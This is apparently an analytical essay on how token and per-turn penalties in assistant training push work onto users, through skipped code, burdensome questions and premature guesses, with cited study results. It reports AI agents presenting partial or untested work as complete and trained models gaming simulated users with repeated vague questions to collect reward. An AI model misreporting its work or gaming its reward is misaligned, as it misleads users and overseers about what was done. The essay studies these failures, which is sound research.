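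Some rewards favour longer answers. Clark and colleagues note that training on human ratings has tended to do this, so they connect compression with training on automatically checked answers. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) describes a run without a length penalty in which the reasoning stayed about the same length while the answers grew rapidly. Adding a penalty shortened the answers and let the reasoning grow. Where the task score already favours length, a token charge may only cancel that bias. In the script example, nothing offsets the charge because the score comes from tests, which give no credit for length.

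### Skipped steps and partial lists

Users complained about unfinished answers before most of this research was done. In late 2023, they reported that GPT-4 was leaving comments such as "rest of the code here" in place of code they had asked for. In January 2024, OpenAI released a new preview version, which it said was meant to reduce this "laziness". OpenAI did not publish a cause, so although the episode shows that an assistant can leave work to its users, it is not evidence that charging for tokens was the reason.

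To measure the problem, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek prompts with explicit requirements, then repeated them with an extra instruction to be as exhaustive as possible. Asked for a 1,000-word essay, GPT-4o wrote 326 words and DeepSeek wrote 130. With the extra instruction they wrote 988 and 712, so both could write more than they first had. When asked for at least eight challenges in AI alignment, GPT-4o listed five, with no note that the list was incomplete.

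All five results in their table left something out, but that is a very small sample, and both models are now old. The second condition also raised the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, so the extra instruction may not explain the whole difference. Ma and Liu hypothesize that developers went too far in tuning the models to be concise.

Very long answers fail for other reasons too. *LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) asked 26 models for texts of between 16 and 8,192 words. At the longest setting, the models stopped early or declined the task in more than 10% of cases on average. When asked to count their own words, the models typically overestimated on long texts, and a model that overestimates how much it has written will stop too soon. Some refusals appeared even in a base model, before any assistant training, so a penalty added later could not have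 caused those.

Most evidence about skipped steps comes from the reasoning a model does before it answers. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) tested a penalty on the length of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's whole output. Reasoning became more than 56% shorter on average, but accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, fell by 3.9% because the penalty removed necessary steps along with redundant ones. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers a recommendation model, explains that a short output may mean either that the request was obvious or that the model guessed, and a plain length penalty treats the two alike. In that project, continued pressure to shorten outputs eventually removed the reasoning altogether.

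The task score fell here, so these are failures, not work shifted onto users. They still support the premise about training, and more strongly than one might expect, because the penalty removed useful steps even though the reward also counted correct answers. If a simulated user had corrected the mistakes, the scores would have fallen less and the pressure to skip steps would have been stronger.

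### Missing code in 2026

Training can only reinforce an omission that the model already makes sometimes, and small code models make many. In *Decalage* (2026), a study of small models that wrote C++ from written requirements, 27.8% of the functions were stubs with no working logic, and 18.2% were completely empty. Some had a comment such as "in a real implementation" where the logic should have been. The study put no price on tokens. It points instead to the input, which gave the models requirements but no design, so they had to invent the data their functions would use and mostly did not.

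Much stronger models also leave projects incomplete. *Take It From Here* (2026) gave coding agents the history of an ongoing project and asked them to continue it. Across six configurations, the agents fully delivered an average of 4.95% of 37 targets. The best, GPT-6 Astra, fully delivered four (10.81%). The study mainly investigates the difficulty of working out from the history what the project still requires, so brevity may not have contributed to these failures.

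An omission is worse for the user if the agent does not mention it. In 22.58% of the episodes that Tang and colleagues studied, the agent misreported its own work, typically by presenting something partial or untested as complete. That share rose between February 2025 and April 2026, although misalignment of all kinds became less frequent per user turn. If users believe the agent's report, they will discover the gap only later, when it is probably harder to fix.

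The length of the code is a poor guide to whether anything is missing, so anyone looking for omissions has to check what the program does. *ProgramBench* (2026) tested models on rebuilding existing programs from scratch. Even the high-scoring solutions had a median length of 1,173 lines, compared with 3,068 for the originals. The models put most of the code into a few files and wrote fewer, longer functions.

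One recent case connects brevity with worse code. In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code, its coding agent, that limited text between actions to 25 words and final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that several weeks of internal testing had found no harm. After users complained about quality, the company ran a broader set of tests, and on one of them the instruction lowered performance by 3% for two models. The company withdrew the instruction after four days. This was an instruction rather than a trained penalty. Extra work that users did themselves would have been even harder to detect than this drop in a task score.

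Other evidence suggests that today's coding agents don't try especially hard to save tokens. *Termination Lag* (2026) finds that they often have a correct fix early and keep working anyway. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave agents repair tasks containing obstacles they could overcome only with outside help. Within a few steps, the agents usually came across evidence that they needed help, but they rarely acted on it, and 34% of runs used up their whole budget. Giving the agents a tool for asking for help cut that to 6.7%. If developers had trained these agents under a strong penalty on all tokens, one would expect them to stop sooner. The result does not rule out a penalty on the visible reply alone, because an agent can work for an hour and still return a terse or incomplete report.

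An experiment like the one on wording could show how much charging for tokens contributes to omitted work. Researchers would train two copies of an assistant with a simulated user who can complete missing code, charge only one copy for tokens, and count the gaps each leaves. Without this comparison, the claim that charging for tokens leads assistants to omit work rests on the arithmetic, the frequency of stubs and partial lists, and the effects of length penalties on wording and reasoning.

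Some gaps also save the user work. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Guessing to Placeholding*, examined 3 million interactions with a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. In 61% of cases, users edited a suggestion after accepting it, or rejected it and then wrote something very similar. Zhu and colleagues trained models to leave a marked placeholder at the uncertain points, so that the user could jump to each one and fill it in. A placeholder is better than a guess when

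**chance that the guess is right < 1 − (cost of filling a gap ÷ cost of fixing an error)**

If filling a gap takes three seconds and fixing a wrong guess takes ten, the model should leave a gap whenever it is less than 70% sure. By the paper's measure, leaving gaps this way reduced expected editing effort by 19% to 50%. The result assumes that filling a gap takes less effort than correcting an error, which is plausible for a single value but much less so for half a program.

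Their reward charges for the user's editing, so it favours leaving gaps where the model lacks information. Charging for tokens instead favours leaving out long passages, including routine code that the assistant would almost certainly have written correctly. In the date-cleaning script, the useful gap is one clearly marked setting for the date format in an otherwise complete program, but leaving it blank saves almost no tokens.

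## Free user answers: questions that hand work back

An assistant can also leave work to the user by asking a question. Suppose someone reports a software bug in one vague sentence and the assistant replies, "Can you tell me more?", which is about six tokens. At the earlier rate of 0.2 points per 1,000 assistant tokens, the assistant is charged roughly 0.001 points, so asking is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a correct result by little more than a tenth of a percentage point.

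The user's reply can be much longer. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used a language model to shorten detailed requests into vague ones. In their software tasks, the average request shrank from 193.8 words to 11.4. Typing the missing 182 words would take about four and a half minutes at 40 words a minute. At $20 an hour, that time is worth about $1.50, the price of nearly 38,000 tokens, but a penalty on assistant tokens doesn't include it.

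The reply may also replace far more than its own length. If the user says which file contains the bug, the assistant doesn't have to search the code, which could take thousands of tokens of reasoning and commands. When the penalty includes hidden tokens, a vague question is also cheaper than a precise one, because the assistant doesn't have to work out what is missing. The user has to do that instead. (This is how the four open questions about the date-cleaning script came to score better than asking once.)

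A token penalty mostly encourages questions that the assistant could have answered for itself. A question that saves the assistant no work adds tokens, so it lowers the reward unless the answer improves the result.

### Asking or looking

*Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what only the user can say, such as a preference, from facts that an agent can check with its tools, such as the status of a booking. In one example, an airline customer wants a later flight. The agent asks what "later" means, which only the customer knows, but then asks for a ticket number that it could have looked up with its tools, and the task stalls. In another run, the agent looks up the reservation and the available flights without asking what "later" means, and books the wrong flight.

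The data come from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated retail and airline customers and can read and change the company's records. Of the 19,022 steps analysed, 89.1% concerned information available through the tools and 10.9% concerned information held by the user. An agent with access to a company's whole database can look up an unusually large share of what it needs. A chat assistant without tools would have to ask the user much more often.

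To tell the two cases apart, the method samples several interpretations of what the user wants and estimates, under each, how probable the agent's possible next actions are. It then splits the agent's uncertainty about what to do next:

**total uncertainty = disagreement between interpretations + average uncertainty within each**

Both sides are entropies, which are zero when one action is certain and rise as the probabilities spread out. Suppose the date-cleaning assistant considers a day-first and a month-first reading. It is certain what code to write under each reading, but the code differs. The total uncertainty is one bit, all of it from disagreement between the readings, so the assistant should ask. Now suppose the reading doesn't affect its next step, but it cannot decide which of two columns holds the dates. The total is again one bit, but none of it comes from disagreement about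 what the user wants, so the assistant should open the file. An agent that chose between asking, looking and acting this way succeeded in 28.17% of τ-bench tasks on average. It beat the strongest earlier method in the comparison and took 2.17 fewer steps.

Sometimes the user doesn't have the answer yet. *Beyond expert users* (2026) describes a run in which GPT-5.2 helped a simulated shopper who knew at the start only that she wanted an A-line dress with no hood or pockets. The model asked 20 questions, eight of them before it looked at the catalogue. The shopper could answer only some of them, and several were repeats, including more than one about pockets. The questions would have been easier to answer if the model had looked at the catalogue first, because the shopper discovered more of her preferences once it began describing actual dresses. The model then learned quickly and found the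 right dress on the last turn.

### Charging for the effort of answering

Sun and colleagues built these differences into a reward. Their method, PPP (for productivity, proactivity and personalization), adds two terms to the task score. One depends on how much effort the assistant's questions require from the user, and the other on whether the assistant follows the user's preferences about questions, such as being asked only one at a time. They trained an open model with 36 billion parameters on two tasks: finding which functions to change to fix a bug, and answering difficult research questions by searching a collection of documents.

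The simulated user holds the full request and sorts each question into one of three classes:

- **Low effort:** the answer is already in the full request. There is no penalty.
- **Medium effort:** the answer is not in the request, so the user thinks about the question and then replies "I don't know" or something similar. The penalty is 0.1.
- **High effort:** the user would have to do extra work, such as reading documentation or exploring the code. The penalty is 0.5.

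The assistant also earns a bonus of 0.05 if all its questions are low-effort. In the research task, a question about the user's preferences or the scope of the request counts as reasonable, while a question about something the agent should retrieve itself does not.

The task score runs from 0 to 1, so a high-effort question has to raise it by more than half a point to be worth asking. However, the algorithm limits each total reward to between 0 and 1 before comparing conversations, so burdensome questions don't lower the reward of a conversation with a task score of zero.

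In a preliminary test, Sun and colleagues varied the effort terms:

| Effort terms in the reward | Questions per session | Good questions | Share that were good |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 4.65 | 2.39 | 51% |
| Penalties | 0.81 | 0.72 | 90% |
| Penalties and bonus | 1.10 | 1.02 | 93% |

When user effort was free, the assistant asked more than two poor questions per session. The penalties reduced that to an average of fewer than one per ten sessions, but they also removed most of the good questions. The bonus restored only some of those.

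In the main experiment, the average rose from 0.5 to 1.2 questions per session over 200 training steps with the full reward, mostly through low-effort questions. Medium-effort questions increased at first and then declined, while high-effort ones stayed negligible. Without the effort reward, medium- and high-effort questions kept increasing.

That second version was still rewarded for following preferences as well as for its task score. One of the 12 training preferences penalizes the assistant for asking fewer than three times. Another penalizes it for asking anything, and two more penalize late questions or more than one round of them, so the net effect is unclear. A version trained only on task success is a cleaner test of what happens when training doesn't penalize user effort, and its results are less dramatic. After training, the share of sessions rated low-effort fell from 43.70% to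 42.45% in the coding task and rose from 37.60% to 39.60% in the research task.

Those shares probably understate the burden. The rating also counts a session as high-effort if the assistant gets a vague request wrong without asking anything, so an assistant's rating can improve because it solves more tasks, even if its questions get worse. I put more weight on the coefficient test than on these shares, but the test is small and the paper gives few details about it.

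The extra questions did not produce better work. On the coding task, the version without the effort reward scored 53.35, against 56.26 for full PPP and 56.77 for training on task success alone. On the research task, the scores were 23.00, 26.63 and 25.45, respectively. If the extra questions also saved no assistant tokens, they added work for users without reducing the assistant's.

The effort ratings also depend on which model simulates the user. Sun and colleagues tested the same trained assistant with several simulated users, which also rated its questions. The share of low-effort coding sessions was 75.55% with GPT-5-Nano, the model used in training, and 89.45% with GPT-5, although the task score barely changed. The classification also assumes that a real user has the full request in mind. In one example, the assistant tried for many turns to reproduce a confusing error and then asked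 what sequence of operations had caused it. The simulated user gave the exact sequence at once, and the question counted as low-effort because the answer was in the bug report. A person who had only seen the error message might have needed time to reconstruct the steps.

Sun and colleagues then recruited 33 people with programming experience, who worked through 300 sessions with three anonymized assistants. Participants gave PPP an average overall rating of 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the model it was trained from and 3.79 for GPT-5. PPP asked questions in 98% of sessions, compared with 35% for the other two, and participants considered the number about right 79% of the time. However, it asked more high-effort questions than either alternative, as well as more low-effort ones. Some participants complained about excessive or generic questions, or said the assistant went in circles when they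 could not supply a detail.

PPP resolved 71% of the problems and its untrained original resolved 70%, so better solutions don't explain why people preferred PPP. They may have valued being consulted, or the questions may have made the work easier to follow. We can't tell from the ratings whether the questions saved them time. The participants could also see the full problem description and a correct fix while they answered, so answering was probably easier for them than it would be for someone reporting a real bug. Even so, the trained assistant did not avoid high-effort questions as well with people as it did in simulation.

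### When the simulated user reveals too much

Under PPP, a question is bad if it is hard to answer, but an easy question can also leave the user to work out what the assistant needs. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, while training a small model, the clarifier, to ask questions on behalf of a τ-bench agent. After each tool call, the clarifier either asks the simulated customer one question or does nothing.

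They reward each question for how much the exchange reveals about the customer's goal:

**R = [log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x)] ÷ L**

Here G is the customer's true goal written out in L tokens, x is the conversation so far, Q is the question and A is the answer. The clarifier itself computes both probabilities, first without Q and A and then with them. The reward is positive if the answer makes the true goal more probable, and zero if there is no question.

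In one example, a customer wants to exchange a pair of sneakers. When the assistant asks how she wants to pay, she gives her gift card number, and the average log-probability of the goal rises from −3.26 to −2.62. The question gets a reward of 0.65, which means a typical token of the goal became about 1.9 times as probable. Asking her to confirm that she still wants the exchange adds no new information and gets a reward of −0.05.

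This reward does not penalize the clarifier for demanding effort from the customer. In preliminary experiments, the clarifier soon learned to repeat vague questions such as "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" The simulated customer had been instructed to cooperate and reveal its goal gradually, so it answered each vague question by revealing the next part. The clarifier therefore earned high rewards without learning to identify what was missing. Repeating vague questions did not work in harder cases that needed a specific detail, and it produced unnatural loops of dialogue.

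The same question would make a real customer diagnose the problem herself. She would have to guess which information the agent was missing, and she might reasonably say that there is nothing else. So the strategy worked partly because the simulated customer knew exactly what information the task required.

During training, Deng and colleagues replaced the standard customer with a stricter one. The stricter customer answers vague questions with "No, that's all" or "Just do what I asked", and gives details only when asked a specific, relevant question. To earn a reward, the clarifier then has to work out for itself what information is missing. The researchers used the standard customer again for testing.

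After training, the clarifier asked fewer questions and the agent succeeded more often. With an 8-billion-parameter agent, the untrained clarifier asked 4.2 questions per task and the agent succeeded 14.9% of the time, slightly below its 15.4% with no clarifier. The trained clarifier asked 1.3 questions per task, and success rose to 17.8%. Across five agents, average success rose from 23.6% without a clarifier to 27.3% with the trained one, with 0.3 extra steps per task.

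These gains are modest given that the tests used only 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, so one airline task is worth two percentage points. Deng and colleagues also do not report results for a clarifier trained fully with the cooperative customer, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the stricter customer. The reward also ignores how much effort an answer takes. A specific question that sends a real customer searching through old emails for an order number earns as much as one she can answer from memory. The clarifier's prompt forbids it from asking for data that the tools could retrieve, but this rule is not part of the reward.

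Whether a vague question helps depends largely on how the user responds to it. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, give an example in which a simulated user wants a figure from a financial table but doesn't say which year. One model asks "Could you provide more context?" The user merely restates the request, and the model gives a wrong answer. A model trained to ask informative questions asks which period the user means, is told 2019 and answers correctly.

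A limit on the user's patience discourages wasted questions even without an explicit penalty. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, the simulated user never volunteers a detail that the assistant has not asked about, and may stop answering after an unknown number of questions. A vague question therefore uses up a chance to ask a better one. In the study with real people (76 participants and 456 sessions), the trained assistant got the better results already mentioned while asking significantly fewer questions and taking less of participants' total time. Because participants decided when to stop, this is better evidence of a lower burden than a simulated score would be.

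### Checking for vague questions

A reward for information does not always lead to vague questions. *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards the assistant when a reply changes what it does next. The method compares the probability of the assistant's next action given the actual reply with its probability given the placeholder "No information found." A broad question that draws a long answer might change the next action a lot without supplying anything useful, so Kong and colleagues checked which questions earned the most reward.

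They compared targeted questions, such as a request for an order number, with generic ones, such as "Could you tell me more?" They also tested the method without its gate, which gives the information reward the most weight when all the conversations in a group have similar task scores and less weight as the scores diverge.

| Measure | With the gate | Without it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Targeted questions among the top-earning 10% of turns | 58.8% | 32.3% |
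| Generic questions among the top-earning 10% of turns | 12.4% | 31.2% |
| Average reward for a targeted question | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Average reward for a generic question | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Correlation between response length and reward | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Average turns per conversation | 10.4 | 13.5 |

Targeted questions also earned more than generic ones that drew responses of similar length, but this advantage disappeared when the gate was removed. The longer conversations did not help with the tasks either. Removing the gate lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average benchmark score from 0.455 to 0.400.

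This check is useful because it shows that the problem depends on how the information reward is combined with the task score. But the generic category includes greetings such as "How can I help you today?", which give the user no work. The figures also describe which turns earned high rewards, and a measure of how much work each question gave the user would be more informative. A targeted question can also be a burden if the user has to search for the answer.

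Vague questions are one of several ways to exploit a simulated user. *LOGIGEN* (2026) reports that an agent trained with a very predictable simulated user earned higher rewards, and earned them sooner, than one trained with a more varied user. Tests with a different model playing the user showed that the agent's actual competence had declined, because it had adapted to the quirks of the first one. More varied simulated users reduced the problem. That variety would make a single trick less reliable, but it would not penalize the agent for demanding effort from the user.

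### What a token penalty would change

In at least some versions of their experiments, Sun et al., Deng et al. and Kong et al. did not penalise the assistant for using the user's effort. None penalised assistant tokens. Their results therefore support one premise of the argument about token penalties, that training can teach an assistant to rely on the user's help when that help is not penalised. They do not show whether a token penalty makes an assistant do so more often.

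A token charge would probably do little to stop the vague questions Deng and colleagues saw. Their example is about 12 tokens long, so the charge would be 0.0024 points at the rate used above. A user's reply that reveals part of the goal could easily be worth more than that.

A token penalty could also change when the assistant asks. In the example of the confusing error, the agent spent many turns trying to reproduce the problem before it asked the user. A penalty on all assistant tokens would count those turns, so training would favour asking at the start. Here that would have been better for the user too, since only the user knew the sequence of operations and an early question would have shortened the wait. But the penalty would favour an early question just as much if the agent had needed to know which function contained the bug, and the user would then have had to search for it.

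The two-copy experiment suggested for missing code would also work here, using PPP without its effort terms. The total number of questions would not be a good measure, because a token penalty may discourage idle questions while encouraging ones that replace work. If the argument is right, the copy penalized for tokens should ask more often for things it could have looked up, even if it asks fewer questions overall.

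## Charging only for user turns: guessing instead of asking

A penalty on user turns reduces the assistant's reward by a fixed amount for each user reply, but not for the tokens the assistant writes. Asking a question, which barely reduces the reward under a token penalty, now reduces it more than answering does. The surest way to avoid the penalty is to answer at once. The risk is a premature guess, an answer based on an unchecked assumption when a question would have been worth the penalty.

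Let *q* be the price of one reply and ΔS the amount by which asking is expected to raise the task score. A question that takes *n* replies to settle raises the reward only if

**ΔS > q·n**

In the date-cleaning example, asking about the format takes one user reply and raises the task score from 0.60 to 0.95. The gain is 0.35, so the assistant should ask if the charge for that reply is below 0.35 and guess if it is higher.

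| Behaviour | Task score | User replies | Reward at 0.2 per reply | Reward at 0.4 per reply | User minutes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ask once, then write the full script | 0.95 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 2 |
| Guess the format | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 7 |
| Write half and leave the rest | 0.95 | 2 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 12 |
| Ask four open questions | 0.95 | 4 | 0.15 | −0.65 | 9 |

A penalty of 0.2 per user turn works well. It ranks the user's best option first and the four open questions last, whereas the token penalty ranked those questions above asking once. At 0.4, guessing ranks first by 0.05 points, although the user spends an average of five more minutes on repairs, which the penalty doesn't count.

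A charge per user turn is therefore harmful only when it exceeds the gain from a question worth asking, but that gain varies from request to request. Here, a reply takes the user one minute and a repair takes 15, so the user benefits from any question that raises the chance of a right result by more than about 7 percentage points. A fair charge would therefore be about 0.07. At 0.2, the assistant asks about the date format but guesses at a detail where a question would add only 10 points. That guess saves the user a minute but adds a minute and a half of expected repairs.

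The threshold also assumes that the training algorithm compares raw rewards. Suppose the assistant always guesses that the month comes first, which is right for 60% of users, and that asking always works. For that 60%, guessing and asking both produce a correct script, so their rewards differ only by the charge for asking. If the algorithm divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, guessing gains as large an advantage with these users as asking gains with the other 40%. Guessing wins more often, so training favours it for any positive charge. The effect is weaker if the assistant varies its guesses within a group, because some of them then fail and asking scores better.

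### Turn prices in older systems

Turn penalties are older than today's assistants. In *Transferable Dialogue Systems and User Simulators*, Tseng, Dai and colleagues (2021) call it common practice to reward a dialogue system for completing the task and subtract a small penalty at each turn to discourage long conversations. They cite work going back to 2014.

Researchers trained a system that helps users find places such as hotels, together with a simulated user. Under the usual reward, the system's success rate rose from 58.0% to 71.6%. It reached 73.0% under a different reward, which rewarded the system for requesting a detail it had not asked for before or for giving a correct answer, and penalized it otherwise. When they trained only the system and left the simulated user fixed, the two rewards produced almost equal results. A small turn penalty evidently did little harm here, probably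 because the system could not find the right hotel without learning what the user wanted.

Li, Miller and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Through Dialogue Interactions by Asking Questions*, put the price on the question itself. Their program answered questions about films and could first ask its teacher one question, such as whether a misspelled request meant "which film did Tom Hanks appear in". A right final answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1. Asking cost between 0 and 2 points, an amount they describe as modelling the teacher's patience. Turning a wrong answer into a right one is worth 2 points on this scale, so asking pays when

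**price < 2 × (accuracy after asking − accuracy without asking)**

In separate tests, the program didn't choose whether to ask. When the answer was missing from its database, it got less than 1% of questions right without asking and 88.5% right after asking. At those accuracies, asking is worthwhile as long as the penalty for it is below about 1.75. For misspelled questions, asking raised accuracy only from 74.2% to 80.7%, so the penalty would have to be below 0.13.

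When the program could choose whether to ask, it behaved much as the rule predicts. Programs missing knowledge always asked when the charge was low, but they asked less as it rose, and their accuracy fell. Programs that already had what they needed stopped asking sooner, and their accuracy held up better. PPP's penalties on burdensome questions, described earlier, likewise removed most of the good questions along with the bad.

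### What limits on questions cost

A hard limit on questions is cruder than a price, but it shows how results change when an assistant can ask fewer of them. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra, on 382 tasks in online retail, airline service, phone support and shopping. The simulated users gave details only when asked. Each agent could ask at most one, two or three optional questions, not counting the identity checks and confirmations that company policy required. Once an agent reached its limit, the software blocked further questions and told it to proceed with what it knew.

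The number of questions is a crude measure of what they cost the user, so Zhang and colleagues defined an attention cost:

**attention cost = sum over questions of [1 + (1 − readability ÷ 20) + (1 − value ÷ 10)]**

A language model rates each question from 0 to 20 for how easy it is to read and from 0 to 10 for its value. A question gets a high value only if the task needs the answer, the user can supply it, and the agent can't get it from the conversation or its tools. The charge for a question with a readability of 16 and a value of 8 is 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 units, and the charge for the worst possible question is 3.

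Without a limit on questions, the agents asked 2.84 per task and averaged 49.4 points out of 100. When they could not ask any, they averaged 35.4, so asking added 14 points.

| Limit | Attention cost saved | Points lost | Total reward kept | Gain from asking kept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One question | 73% | 7.1 | 86% | 49% |
| Two questions | 52% | 4.0 | 92% | 71% |
| Three questions | 36% | 2.8 | 94% | 80% |

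A limit of one question removed half of the reward that asking added. The limits' effect looks smaller as a share of total reward because the agents could earn much of that reward without asking anything. In the shopping tasks, one question preserved 93% of the gain from asking, but in the other three domains it preserved only 20% to 35%.

A limit can still be the better choice for someone who dislikes interruptions. Zhang and colleagues divide the reward lost under the limit by the attention saved, which gives a break-even point of about 0.02 per unit of attention. A user who would give up more than two points of reward out of 100 to avoid one unit is better off with the limit. A typical question takes roughly 1.5 units, so the break-even point is about 0.03 per question. If a reply takes one minute and the user's time is worth $20 an hour, the limit is better for tasks worth less than about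 $11. This conversion is only a rough guide because the study did not time any replies.

The results also suggest that a turn price would start to discourage questions at about 0.05 per reply, because each question added about 5 points on average across all models and domains. That threshold is far below the 0.35 in the script example. In phone support, GPT-6 Astra gained 31.9 points from 1.6 questions per task, or about 0.20 per question. GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions in the same tasks and gained 5.5 points, or about 0.01 per question. At a price of 0.1, Astra's average question would still be worth asking but GPT-4.1's would not, so a designer can't choose a safe turn price without knowing how useful the assistant's questions are.

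How much a question helps also depends on the user. In a smaller test on 60 tasks, limiting Astra to one question lowered its score by 20 points when the simulated users disclosed details only on request. The same limit lowered its score by 2.5 points with the benchmark's original users, who required fewer questions. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that either kind of user is more realistic.

On some tasks, information from the user matters far more than these averages suggest. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) contains 516 tasks in simulated shopping, music and other apps, and in each the agent needs something from the user, such as which of two shirts to return. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 41.8% of them when it had to find out what it needed, and on 78.1% when the researchers supplied the missing knowledge. The model could ask questions in the first condition, so the 36-point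 gap comes from information that it failed to obtain or use. A high turn price would probably widen that gap.

### Questions that tire people

Charging per user turn counts every reply the same, even though some are more tiring than others. Zhang and colleagues had two professional annotators compare 120 pairs of conversations without knowing which agent or limit had produced them. In the 60 pairs where both conversations contained the same number of questions, the annotators judged the one with the higher attention cost to be more tiring 75% of the time when they expressed a preference.

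Most of that agreement came from the value score, which alone matched the annotators' overall judgments 73.6% of the time, compared with 57.3% for the readability score and 56.7% for the questions' word count. People apparently minded pointless questions more than long ones. However, the selected pairs differed much more in value than in readability, so the comparison was unlikely to detect an effect of difficult wording.

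In the other 60 pairs, one conversation had more questions than the other. The annotators called the questions in the longer list more burdensome in 90.8% of cases, but called the conversation containing them more tiring overall in only 62.5%. The annotators were only reading transcripts, and someone who has to stop work to answer might react differently. Even so, the results suggest that the number of replies is a poor measure of user effort.

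An agent can save the user's attention by choosing its questions better. In one version, the agent checked each proposed question against a record of what the user had already said. At the same limits, this reduced the attention required of the user by another 13% and lost 0.8 points. The check removed 20% of the low-value questions but only 5% of the high-value ones. A price per user turn is the same for both kinds, so an assistant learns the difference only from their effect on the task score.

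### When the first guess is wrong

In the script example, the user repairs a wrong guess outside the conversation. Suppose the user instead complains and gets a correct script. The final script is then at least as good as if the assistant had asked, but guessing takes an average of 0.4 user replies instead of 1, so any charge for user turns favours guessing. This may suit the user if the mistake is obvious. But the charge is the same if the user discovers the mistake only after the script has scrambled the customer records, because the complaint still counts as one reply.

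This strategy relies on the assistant recovering from its mistake, but Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, found that models often did not. Their team split each of 600 complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. In one arithmetic problem, the user first asks how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight, then says in later messages how many snowballs he makes an hour, how many he wants and how quickly they melt.

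The 15 models performed 39% worse on average when the instruction came in pieces than when it came all at once. They kept 95% of their original performance when the same pieces arrived together as a list, so the rewording explains little of the loss. The top tenth of attempts fell by only 16%, so the models could still do the tasks on a good run, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. In a smaller test with two models, performance fell even when the instruction was split into just two pieces.

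Laban and Hayashi blame the loss partly on premature answers. The models filled in missing details with assumptions, proposed complete solutions, and then relied too heavily on those solutions when the real details arrived. The scoring did not penalize wrong early attempts, and a conversation ended successfully as soon as any attempt was right, so the early attempts did harm only through their effect on later ones.

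In another of their experiments, the user restated every detail in a single message at the end of a piecemeal conversation. GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1 to 76.6, compared with 90.9 when it received the same list at the start of a new conversation. The final message contained everything the model needed in both cases, so the 14-point gap between the last two scores is a rough estimate of how much the earlier messages, including the model's own guesses, lowered its score.

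These are old models, and the experiment did not examine how their developers trained them, so it cannot show that turn penalties caused the early answers. Training on single answers would also encourage early answers. The results do show that the harm from a premature guess can go beyond the one reply needed to correct it.

Newer work suggests that the problem has eased for some systems but not disappeared. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that look up documents before answering. Most still became less accurate and less reliable when a question arrived over several turns, but at least one kept nearly all of its single-turn performance. With some methods of document search, combining the conversation into one question recovered the whole loss. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) tested a harder case in which users also revised their requests.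 Accuracy fell by up to roughly 30% relative to single-turn versions, and DeepSeek V3.2 lost about that much on database queries. That test is less relevant to guessing, because an early answer may have been right until the user's request changed.

### Asking more often is not enough

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, found that whether asking more questions helps an assistant depends heavily on when it asks them. They studied small agents, with 2 or 4 billion parameters, that made bookings and handled shop orders for a simulated user. After the opening message, each sentence in the user's replies had up to a 40% chance of being replaced by a marker for inaudible speech. The software did not tell the simulated user that anything was missing.

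In the booking tasks, warning the agent that replies might be incomplete made it ask five times as often after a turn with missing speech. Success rose by 1.9 points for an untrained agent and fell by 1.2 points for a trained one, both within the noise, whereas training the agent had raised success by 16.8 points.

Bao and colleagues then copied 150 of these conversations at a point where the user's reply had lost something, and continued each copy in several ways:

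| What happened next | Gain over leaving the reply incomplete |
|---|---:|
| The agent received the full reply | 11.0 points |
| The agent asked the user to repeat once, at that point | 4.5 points |
| The agent asked whenever anything was missing | 1.3 points |
| The agent learned which booking details were missing | 1.5 points |

A single well-timed question recovered 41% of the loss, while asking every time recovered 12%. An audit later found that some of the 150 cases were mislabelled. In the 105 correctly labelled cases, the single question recovered 25%, which is a weaker result but still better than the earlier 12% for asking every time.

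This is the best argument that charging for user turns need not do much harm. If most of an agent's questions add nothing, removing them saves the user's time without making the result worse. But the argument works only if training removes the useless questions first, and these agents were poor at telling useless questions from useful ones. When asked which booking details were still missing, the 4-billion-parameter agents also listed more than half of the details they had already received. An agent that can't tell which questions matter may respond to the charge by dropping useful ones too.

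The setting also differs from an ordinary vague request because Bao and colleagues' user had already said what the agent needed, and the agent could see where speech was missing. When a user never mentions the date format, the request doesn't show that anything is missing, and asking may be the only way to find out. In Zhang and colleagues' tasks, where users held details back until asked, stronger models gained a lot from asking.

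Even Bao and colleagues' agents asked some questions that were worth the per-turn charge. In the shop tasks, when an order number or similar detail was missing, the trained agent asked about it 76% of the time, and 94% of these gaps were filled. Filling a gap took 1.4 extra turns and did not reduce the success rate. In the few conversations where a gap remained, the success rate was 28.9 points lower. If a follow-up question prevents all of that loss, it is worth asking at any charge up to about 0.2 per turn, counting a success as 1. The true limit is probably lower, because the conversations with unfilled gaps may have been harder in other ways.

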